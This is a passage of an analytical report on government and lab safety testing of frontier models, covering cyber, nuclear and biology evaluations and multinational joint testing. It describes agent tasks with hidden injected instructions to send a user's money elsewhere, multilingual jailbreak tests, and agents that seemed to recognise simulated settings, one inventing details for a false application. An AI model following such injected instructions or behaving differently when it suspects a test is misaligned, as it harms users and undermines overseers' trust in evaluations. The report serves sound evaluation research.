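The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, and its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% in November to 49% in December. The June version's score fell from 46% to 30%. Neither model had changed. US AISI had raised the number of attempts per task from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100, but it had also capped the running time of tools at two hours per attempt, whereas in November an attempt could in principle last ten hours. The cap may explain the fall, though the o1 report does not discuss it.

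The December average also covers eight tasks, although the text says nine. The missing task cannot be the cause, because excluding it from the November results gives 58% and 44%. The o1 report warns that its error bars leave out the effect of changing the agent's design, so a reader who relied on them alone would have been too confident.

The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they accepted that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. On a set of tasks with tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The early version's defects are a likely reason for this gap, which seems too large to reflect ability alone.

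Both reports also contain inconsistent figures. The o1 report's summary lists the model's success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks as 46%, but its detailed results and NIST's public summary list 36%. There were 13 such tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 13 gives 36%. A company with a release threshold of 40% would need to know which figure was right. The Sonnet report has a smaller discrepancy, listing the best reference model's MLAgentBench score as both 48% and 46%. Such mistakes are understandable in work done quickly, and the institutes called their findings preliminary.

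The institutes also reported that they had little time, tried one basic agent design and spent much less than it would have cost to have a person do the tasks, all of which could make a model look weaker than it was. In November they had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair. UK AISI had few challenges at the level of an experienced professional and none at the level of a state-backed attacker, and said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate to release.

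### Who supplied what

Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models, so they controlled which version the US and UK institutes tested and for how long. The institutes ran the test environments, adjusted the agents on practice tasks, and then ran the full task sets.

Other parts of government supplied much of the knowledge of threats. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the models' attempts at Cybench and commented on how realistic the challenges were and how the models might perform in real operations. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped US AISI with biology. In the UK, the Home Office suggested and reworded items for a private set of criminal requests used in the safeguards tests.

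US AISI relied on public benchmarks from outside researchers, which it repaired and adapted. UK AISI used 32 private cyber challenges, written by its own and outside experts, and 15 from a public competition. METR supplied just over half of UK AISI's sets of software and reasoning tasks, and one set came from OpenAI's public collection of tests.

The two institutes used the same basic agent design and the same way of calculating errors, and US AISI ran its agent tests on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. They also discussed methods and interpretation. But each chose its own tasks and ran its own tests, so the joint reports contain two separate evaluations. Because the tasks differed, neither institute could directly confirm the other's scores.

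UK AISI said it kept challenges private because private tasks can represent specific misuse scenarios and are less likely to appear in a model's training data. The upgraded Sonnet scored slightly lower on the private challenges than on the public ones. This could be a sign of contamination, but there were too few tasks to tell. UK AISI also withheld its biology findings, saying only that it was not publishing them "at this time". The biology results it had published in May were for unnamed models.

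The institutes showed their initial findings to the developers before release and published the reports themselves. The o1 report does not mention any right for OpenAI to approve the text. The developers' own documents contained much less detail. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing, and OpenAI acknowledged the tests in its safety document for o1 but left out the results. The public therefore had no detailed account of either evaluation until the model was in use.

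### Later agreements

Testing every new model in this way would take a large staff. In 2025, US AISI's agreement with Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing for AI developers, offered an alternative. The two would develop tests together, and Scale would run them. Scale AI said that developers of any size could then test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with a network of government institutes. It mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. The plan would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities, but developers could keep bad results private.

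In June 2025 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reported Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the centre's evaluations moved closer to national security. They were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The 2024 agreements had used the vaguer phrase "a range of risk areas".

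This focus makes it easier to choose targets, because a demonstrable risk is one for which somebody can already describe the harm and build a test. But it leaves less room for harms that are harder to define, and nothing in the centre's remit suggests it would take up the questions about bias that the UK institute dropped the same year.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that those partnerships were continuing on updated terms. Under the new agreements, CAISI would still test models both before and after release, but it could also test them in classified settings. An interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, brings in national-security experts from across government.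 By then, developers frequently gave CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, much as UK AISI had asked in 2024.

Reports at the time put the number of evaluations at more than 40. CAISI's own announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, confirms the figure and says that some were of advanced models that remained unreleased. But it gives the total just after describing tests before release, assessments after release and other research, and it does not break the number down, so the figure does not show that there were 40 pre-release tests like those of Sonnet and o1.

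Microsoft's agreement covers more than access. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it will work with CAISI on "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for testing how systems behave under attack. It compares this to testing airbags, seatbelts and brakes. Shared methods would help with the problem seen in MLAgentBench, where a rule change altered the scores of unchanged models, but they would not by themselves provide an agreed pass mark like the one a crash test has. Microsoft's separate agreement with UK AISI also covers how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

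By late November 2026 the US centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary.

### Whether developers shape the tests

A company that can refuse access has some power over the people who test its models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. It also cites reports of developers restricting information and demanding very short deadlines.

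The 2024 joint reports support only part of this. Government staff ran the tests, chose the tasks, kept some of them secret and published an unflattering result about Anthropic's safeguards. That result would be hard to explain if the companies had dictated the content. Kalkar and colleagues' claims about timing and access are better supported. OpenAI provided a version of o1 that had trouble with tools, and the institutes had to test that version in the time available. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the June version of the model, had already inferred that UK AISI's access was shallow, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. The post warned that users with more time and better techniques might find dangerous abilities that such testers had missed. The inference is speculative, but the concern is reasonable, and testers' later access to models without safeguards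 partly addresses it.

An institute that relies on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model also has a reason to avoid tests or conclusions that would end the relationship. Neither joint report shows this happening, but such influence would be hard to detect in a published report. Joint development adds a more practical problem, because a company that helps build a dataset knows what is in it and could, even unintentionally, train its models to do well on it.

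The usual reply is that governments know things developers do not. Microsoft says testing for national-security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. Microsoft has an interest in the arrangement, but its point is sound, if limited. A developer cannot steer a test towards easy questions if the questions draw on classified knowledge of how attackers work. The institutes can also develop methods openly with a company and keep the final test items to themselves, as UK AISI did with its 32 cyber challenges.

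Classifying a test protects its content but doesn't address late access, a faulty early version or a company's freedom to withdraw. Fixing those would take a legal duty to provide the model. Classification also helps mainly with national security, since the government has no secret expertise in subjects such as how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager. And secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone who reads the o1 report can see that it gives two different scores for the same cyber test, but only the few people cleared to read a classified evaluation could catch an error in it.

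## Nuclear and biological tests built with US government scientists

A company can't test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon as easily as it can write a hacking challenge with its own staff, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and even knowledge worked out independently may be illegal to share. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

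Biological testing faces a more practical obstacle. Much of the relevant skill is manual, so a realistic test needs a laboratory, trained supervisors and an ethics review. Developers went to the US Department of Energy for help with both problems. Anthropic worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and OpenAI worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for NNSA.

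### From secret knowledge to a filter

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which mattered because a weapons specialist's questions can themselves reveal secrets. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment.

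After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, so the company learned what to look for without seeing the secret information behind it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

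To test the classifier, Anthropic and NNSA needed conversations with known labels. NNSA could not release classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats. So Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated similar ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

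In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that 5.2% of the harmful conversations were labeled benign.

Anthropic did not say how many prompts were benign, but its three percentages are enough to work it out. If h is the harmful share, then

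0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

and h is about 0.73. Out of 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 benign. The detection rate is therefore fairly solid, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 91% to 97%. The perfect record on benign prompts is weaker evidence, since no false alarms in 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it scored the final version on prompts that it had not used for tuning.

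### Why a filter needs both rates

Suppose people have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects with a chatbot, and ten of them are harmful. A filter can catch all ten by flagging every conversation. A filter that flags nothing raises no false alarms and is right 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy is nearly meaningless when harm is this rare.

What the people reviewing the flags need to know is how many of them are real. With a detection rate d, a false-alarm rate f and a harmful share h, the answer is

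share of flags that are real = dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

The table uses a detection rate of 95%, so the filter catches 9.5 of the ten harmful conversations on average.

| False-alarm rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 4.6% | about 4,600 | 0.2% |

If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations, reviewers would have to read about a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. Anthropic's test could not reliably detect a false-alarm rate that low, because such a filter would make no mistakes on 80 benign prompts about 45% of the time.

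The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a portion of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it can't catch harmful conversations that the classifier misses, because the second program only receives flagged conversations.

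In an accidental blind test, some of Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. Anthropic gave no count, and it published neither rate for real traffic. The detection rate would be hard to measure there because nobody knows how many harmful conversations went unnoticed.

### Biology at the laboratory bench

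In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, published a classification of biological tests. It distinguishes three methods: benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies, which often measure uplift. It also sorts tests into four domains: general scientific knowledge; scientific reasoning, such as interpreting a graph; hazardous knowledge, divided by the stages of creating a biological threat; and a model's ability to carry out such work by itself. Testers can also repeat a test with the safeguards on to see what they fail to block.

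The Forum's list of public examples, which it says is incomplete, has 18 entries. Twelve include benchmarks and six include controlled studies. Benchmarks are cheaper, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that they leave out manual skill and don't show whether a novice could get expert-level help from a model. The paper also describes studies of hands-on laboratory work as rare, and those that existed as very small or short.

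OpenAI's project with Los Alamos, announced that July (OpenAI, 2024), was meant to help fill this gap. OpenAI's earlier biological tests had used written answers. In the new study, experts and novices would carry out standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, with help from GPT-4o. They would be able to talk to the model and show it their equipment through a camera. Including both groups would have helped to separate the worry that a model makes beginners competent from the worry that it makes professionals better.

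The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more complex work that could be misused. Los Alamos National Laboratory called them "proxy tasks and materials". Because beginners make mistakes, the project's paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), requires that neither the correct procedure nor any likely mistake could produce anything hazardous.

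### What Los Alamos found

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (July 2025) gave an optimistic first public account of the findings, saying they showed ways in which AI can raise novices' skills. The numerical results, published in December, are much less conclusive.

Ten laboratory employees with no bench experience took part. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. They had three days to make a common laboratory bacterium produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, and anyone who failed could try again. Three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet-only group finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, the totals were four in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet-only group. The paper's text mentions only one second-attempt success in the internet-only group, but its individual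 results show two. Chemical analysis confirmed the product for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet-only group.

If ChatGPT had made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. After two attempts, the gap was one person. A study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 80%. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their work a pilot and say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

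The study also departed from the plan by testing no experts and using text instead of speech and video. In early trials, volunteers had found the voice and camera distracting, and the model often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down.

A larger problem was that the internet group did too well. If most people can finish a task without AI, AI has little room to help, and the study will miss uplift that might matter on a harder task. But the supervisors had helped participants who got stuck, so the internet group's success doesn't show what a novice could do alone.

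Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete and that resembles what a real attacker would do. They expect finding one to take an enormous number of trial runs. As an alternative, they suggest starting with a realistic task and making it harder with a short deadline, missing materials or mislabelled samples. This would probably separate the groups better, but it favours a model that is good at troubleshooting, and a real attacker may not face those obstacles. They also recommend splitting the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails on the first day can still attempt the second day's work.

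More controversially, they argue that such studies should describe how people use the model, not test statistically whether uplift occurred. In their view, people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and nobody yet needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. The pilot supports part of this argument. The trouble with equipment suggested a possible safeguard that a success rate would not have revealed: models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biological laboratory equipment. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how large the uplift is, and a study of ten people is too small to show that. The 2026 paper used a more conventional design, with a preregistered plan, independent judges and what it describes as the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

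### Who can check a secret test

Like other classified evaluations, the nuclear test is hard to check. Outsiders don't know whether the indicators cover the right dangers or whether the 300 prompts were difficult. Anthropic's announcement also left out what NNSA had learned about Claude itself. The published rates measure how well a filter sorts conversations, not how much help the model could have given without it.

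Anthropic responds that NNSA checked the labels and that other developers can adopt the approach, which the company planned to share through the Frontier Model Forum. NNSA's involvement is better than a company checking its own work, but the agency helped build the classifier, so it was not an independent auditor.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed a more general answer in March 2025. Developers would normally publish the research question, general method, main findings and limitations. They would share detailed methods and full threat models only with trusted experts, other developers and government agencies. They would share private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses only with those who need them to make decisions. The Forum acknowledges that openness makes results more credible and easier to replicate, but worries that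 a detailed report could show someone how to misuse a model.

This is a reasonable compromise for test questions. It works less well for threat models, since the public would get a score without the description of the harm needed to interpret it. The Forum also allows developers to withhold more when a model turns out to be dangerous. That is understandable, but it means the detailed public reports will tend to be the reassuring ones. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That would help, because an attacker learns little from such a claim and outsiders have good reason to doubt it.

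Secrecy also leaves a test dependent on very few people. In February 2026, during a dispute over AI safeguards, President Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). CAISI's separate testing agreement with Anthropic was still in force that May. If NNSA withdrew, Anthropic could keep running the classifier but would have almost nobody else to ask whether the indicators were still right.

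### Whether a stand-in predicts the real thing

Neither project tested the dangerous activity itself. The made-up conversations were clearer than real ones, as the false alarms about the news showed. The proinsulin task could understate the risk because it is well documented online, which helps the internet group and may hide uplift that would appear on a more obscure task. It could also overstate the risk because participants received working materials, a full laboratory and expert help, which someone working alone in secret might not have any of.

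Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or more large laboratory studies to find where a model helps people, then building automated tests of those points for later models. The studies would give some evidence that the automated tests measure real help. They would not settle whether results on harmless laboratory work predict results on harmful work, and the tests might become less predictive as models and the ways people use them change.

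Developers have also come to doubt some proxy tests after using them for some time. In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic said it planned to drop one automated biology test because it increasingly doubted that the results were "meaningful proxies" for whether the model's designs would work. It now combines automated tests with expert red-teaming and uplift trials. Even so, it could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied safeguards as if it would. This is a sound response to weak proxies, but it depends on the safeguards being effective.

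A combination of tests can still miss an ability that no single test was built to find. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent using specialised biological software may be able to do things that testers would miss if they examined the agent and the software separately.

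## The institutes' first joint test of one model, November 2024

When the US and UK institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, each used its own tasks, so neither could confirm the other's scores. That same autumn, they and Singapore's AI Safety Institute all ran the same tests on the same model.

The test was the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. In a fact sheet on the launch, NIST (2024) said the United States hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance". Avoiding one would be difficult if a model's score depended on which country tested it.

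The institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that anyone can download and run. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) did not explain the choice, but an open model suited the purpose. The institutes did not depend on a developer for access, and no one could give them a faulty early version, as had happened with o1. They could also compare the model's outputs line by line and publish its name.

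The institutes used three public tests. GSM8K covers school mathematics, SQuAD2.0 tests reading with some questions that the text cannot answer, and MMMLU is a version of the multiple-choice test MMLU in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, but used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect to discover anything new about Llama. Saturation also made it easier to compare the institutes' testing methods, because leading models were already known to score about 95% on GSM8K.

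### School mathematics

GSM8K was difficult for the models of 2021, though Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in it (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on such problems and estimated from the trend that a model trained this way would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to score 80%. Llama 3.1 405B scored about 96% with 405 billion parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than that estimate.

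All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. The US and Singapore used the same eight. The US got 96.4%, the UK got 94.8% and Singapore got 89.9%. The gap between the US and Singapore was more than six times its standard error, so chance could not explain it. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how a program extracted the final answer from the model's text (parsing) and how much text the model was allowed to write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

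Either setting can turn a success into a failure, because GSM8K only counts an answer that exactly matches the correct number. Suppose the model writes that each person gets 6 cookies, "which uses up all 96". A program that takes the last number in the text will record 96, and one that looks for the words "the answer is" will record nothing. If the length limit cuts the model off after it has counted the cookies, it stops before writing the 6. The Network did not publish the faulty outputs, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

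On a test with more than 1,000 problems, Singapore's correction of 6.3 points means that the first run had marked the model wrong on over 60 problems it could solve. Error bars would not have revealed the mistake. Mistakes like these usually make a model look weaker than it is, because a program rarely extracts a correct answer that the model never gave. In a test for a dangerous ability, they would make the model seem safer than it is. Singapore could compare its score with two others, but a government that writes a private test of cyberattacks may have no other scores to check against.

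The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps because the UK used different worked examples. A gap this small is weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability, because some of the problems are faulty. One, for example, starts with ten stalls of cows and ends with twenty. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues put the figure at 5% in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), though their detailed count comes to about 9% of a 300-question sample. Contamination seems to have mattered less. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 41% of GSM8K overlapped with the training data, but estimates that this added only 1.3 points to the 405B base model's score.

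### Reading, and knowing when to abstain

The institutes used SQuAD2.0 to measure closed-domain hallucination, in which a model makes a claim that a supplied text does not support. Each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph, and about half the questions in the test set cannot be answered from their paragraphs. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the example of a paragraph that mentions a 1937 whaling treaty and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called. A careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act", but the paragraph does not name the treaty, so the model should abstain.

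The test's score, F1, measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*SQuAD* (2016), which introduced the original test, mentions people answering the same question with both "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter phrase is the reference and a model gives the longer one, two of the model's four words match (the scoring ignores "the"), so P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, usually written out of 100.

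An unanswerable question has no reference answer to overlap with, so abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. A program that always abstained would score 48.9 on Rajpurkar and colleagues' test set.

The final number therefore mixes two skills. Suppose three models each answer ten questions, five of which are unanswerable:

| Model | Five answerable questions | Five unanswerable questions | F1 | Invented answers |
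|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 5 exact answers (5 points) | Abstains on 2, invents 3 answers (2 points) | 70 | 3 |
| Cautious | 2 exact answers, abstains on 3 (2 points) | Abstains on all 5 (5 points) | 70 | 0 |
| Wordy | 5 correct but long answers (2 points) | Abstains on all 5 (5 points) | 70 | 0 |

The wordy model scores only 0.4 for each correct answer because it puts two-word answers into eight-word sentences. It has made no factual mistakes and the guesser has invented three answers, yet both have an F1 of 70.

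Llama's F1 was 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. This time the institutes had deliberately used different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions without examples, and Singapore gave basic instructions with four. The US gave no examples, but it asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Singapore's examples may have added about four points. The US changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so it is impossible to say which produced its nine-point lead over the UK.

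The Network also did not publish separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, so readers cannot tell whether the American prompt made Llama abstain when it should or just made its answers shorter, which would raise F1 without reducing hallucination. Some later hallucination tests count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

The label "saturated" also fits SQuAD2.0 less well than GSM8K. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that the best systems passed the human score of about 89.5 by March 2019, ten months after the first results, but Llama scored 7 to 16 points below the human score. Flaws in the test may explain part of the shortfall. Vendrow and colleagues found problems with up to 30% of the items in reading tests, and one of SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions reads, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

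The American score is the best guide to what Llama can do on this test. But hallucination is mostly a concern in ordinary use, where few users spend time refining a prompt, so the UK's lower score is probably more relevant. The Network found that reporting the spread of scores across prompts gave a fuller picture than any single score.

Only the US institute ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, for which less training data exists. But the institute wrote its examples of reasoning in English regardless of the language being tested, which may explain some of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

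### Safety in ten languages

The Network's second exercise, in early 2025, applied that lesson to safeguards. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants took 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, and translated all or some of them into each of nine other languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model and human annotators then judged whether each response was acceptable, and the human verdict counted when they disagreed.

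On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the best other language scored higher than English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

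A response could also be acceptable for the wrong reason. Some Telugu responses were harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt, and one French response passed because the model failed to decode a question it was supposed to avoid answering. Moving a prompt to another country could change what it tested. One prompt tested respect for the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in 2016 in Canada, whose institute judged the Cantonese responses.

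The judge model disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The rate was 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, a good overall rate means little when harmful cases are rare. Japan's institute published its counts for 400 Japanese prompts. For one of the two models, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability 19 times, or just under 5%. But the annotators found only 30 unacceptable responses, and the judge accepted 19 of them. For the other model, it accepted 40 of 81. Across both models, the judge missed more than half of the unacceptable responses. The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotators could see the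 judge's verdicts.

The second exercise also tested Mistral Large on cyberattacks, with some prompts in Japanese and Korean. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that, unlike in November, members agreed on their prompting before testing, and that this saved time afterwards.

### Agents in nine languages

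The Network published its third exercise in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. One part used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to somebody else. A few contained a risk that the agent had to spot, such as a password among the tweets it had to post.

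A large, closed model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. A smaller, open model passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% interval of about eight points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

These rates are far below those of the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to achieve in agents. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because failure meant something different in the agent tests. An agent also failed an innocent task if it refused to do it or could not use the tools, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in a failed execution. So the pass rate, like F1, combines two things, here safety and competence.

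An agent could also pass because it was incompetent. The smaller model did better in Farsi than in English on tasks with hidden instructions. Canada's institute suspected that the model was worse at following such instructions in Farsi, and predicted that models would become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

Some agents seemed to recognise that their surroundings were fake. One invented personal details for a false Social Security application and told the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its pass rate is a poor guide to what it would do with real tools.

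Two other models served as judges. One disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators. They sometimes passed agents that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which the annotators counted as partial compliance. A long series of actions is harder to judge than a single reply, but disagreement may also have risen partly because the organisers improved the procedure, this time keeping the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet.

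### Which settings changed the score

In the other part of the third exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia deliberately varied the kind of settings that had caused trouble in November. They gave two open models, E and F, ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench and 79 easier ones from a set called InterCode, and repeated the runs with different settings.

Most of the changes made little difference. Extra instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing a tool, because the agents generally found another way to run the same code. Doubling the length limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it tended to repeat plans that had already failed, so the extra tokens were of little use. A limit lowers the score only when it cuts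 off work that would have succeeded. The Network's November finding that small differences in method can have a large effect still holds, but testers have to find out which differences matter for each model and test.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected the performance of one of the models, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which one. Their detailed results show Model E getting worse at high temperatures and Model F largely unaffected. Their list of key findings, which UK AISI repeats, reverses the two models. The detailed results are more likely to be right because they include the scores at each temperature.

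Some of the tasks were broken. On InterCode, a keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One prompt referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The scores may therefore understate the models' capabilities, as they did for Llama in Singapore's first run.

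### The limits of agreement

None of the three exercises could establish whether a model was safe, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave this warning about the second. GSM8K has no direct connection to any harm. In the later exercises, the Network did not disclose which model received which score, so the results cannot help someone choose between Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

More careful testing would not remove this limit. Singapore and the US both measured about 96% on GSM8K, which was good evidence that they were taking the same measurement. But even if all three institutes had got the same F1 on SQuAD2.0, they would not have known how often Llama invents an answer.

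Replication is still worth the effort because it catches faults that a single team can easily miss, such as a program that misreads answers. But it depends on sharing tasks, code and logs, as the three institutes did in November 2024, and governments can share these much more easily for school mathematics than for classified tests of weapons knowledge. Members have since put what they learned about comparing results into a first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July.

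## NIST's ARIA pilot, which used everyday tasks to stand for risks

The institutes' joint exercises tested models, so they could not show what happens when an ordinary person uses a product built on one. The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained about this gap in 2024. That year another part of NIST, its Information Technology Laboratory, set up the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to study it. ARIA tests finished applications, such as a travel chatbot, together with the people who use them. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, explain that knowing what a system outputs is only a first step, because the output does no good or harm until somebody sees it, makes sense of it and acts on it.

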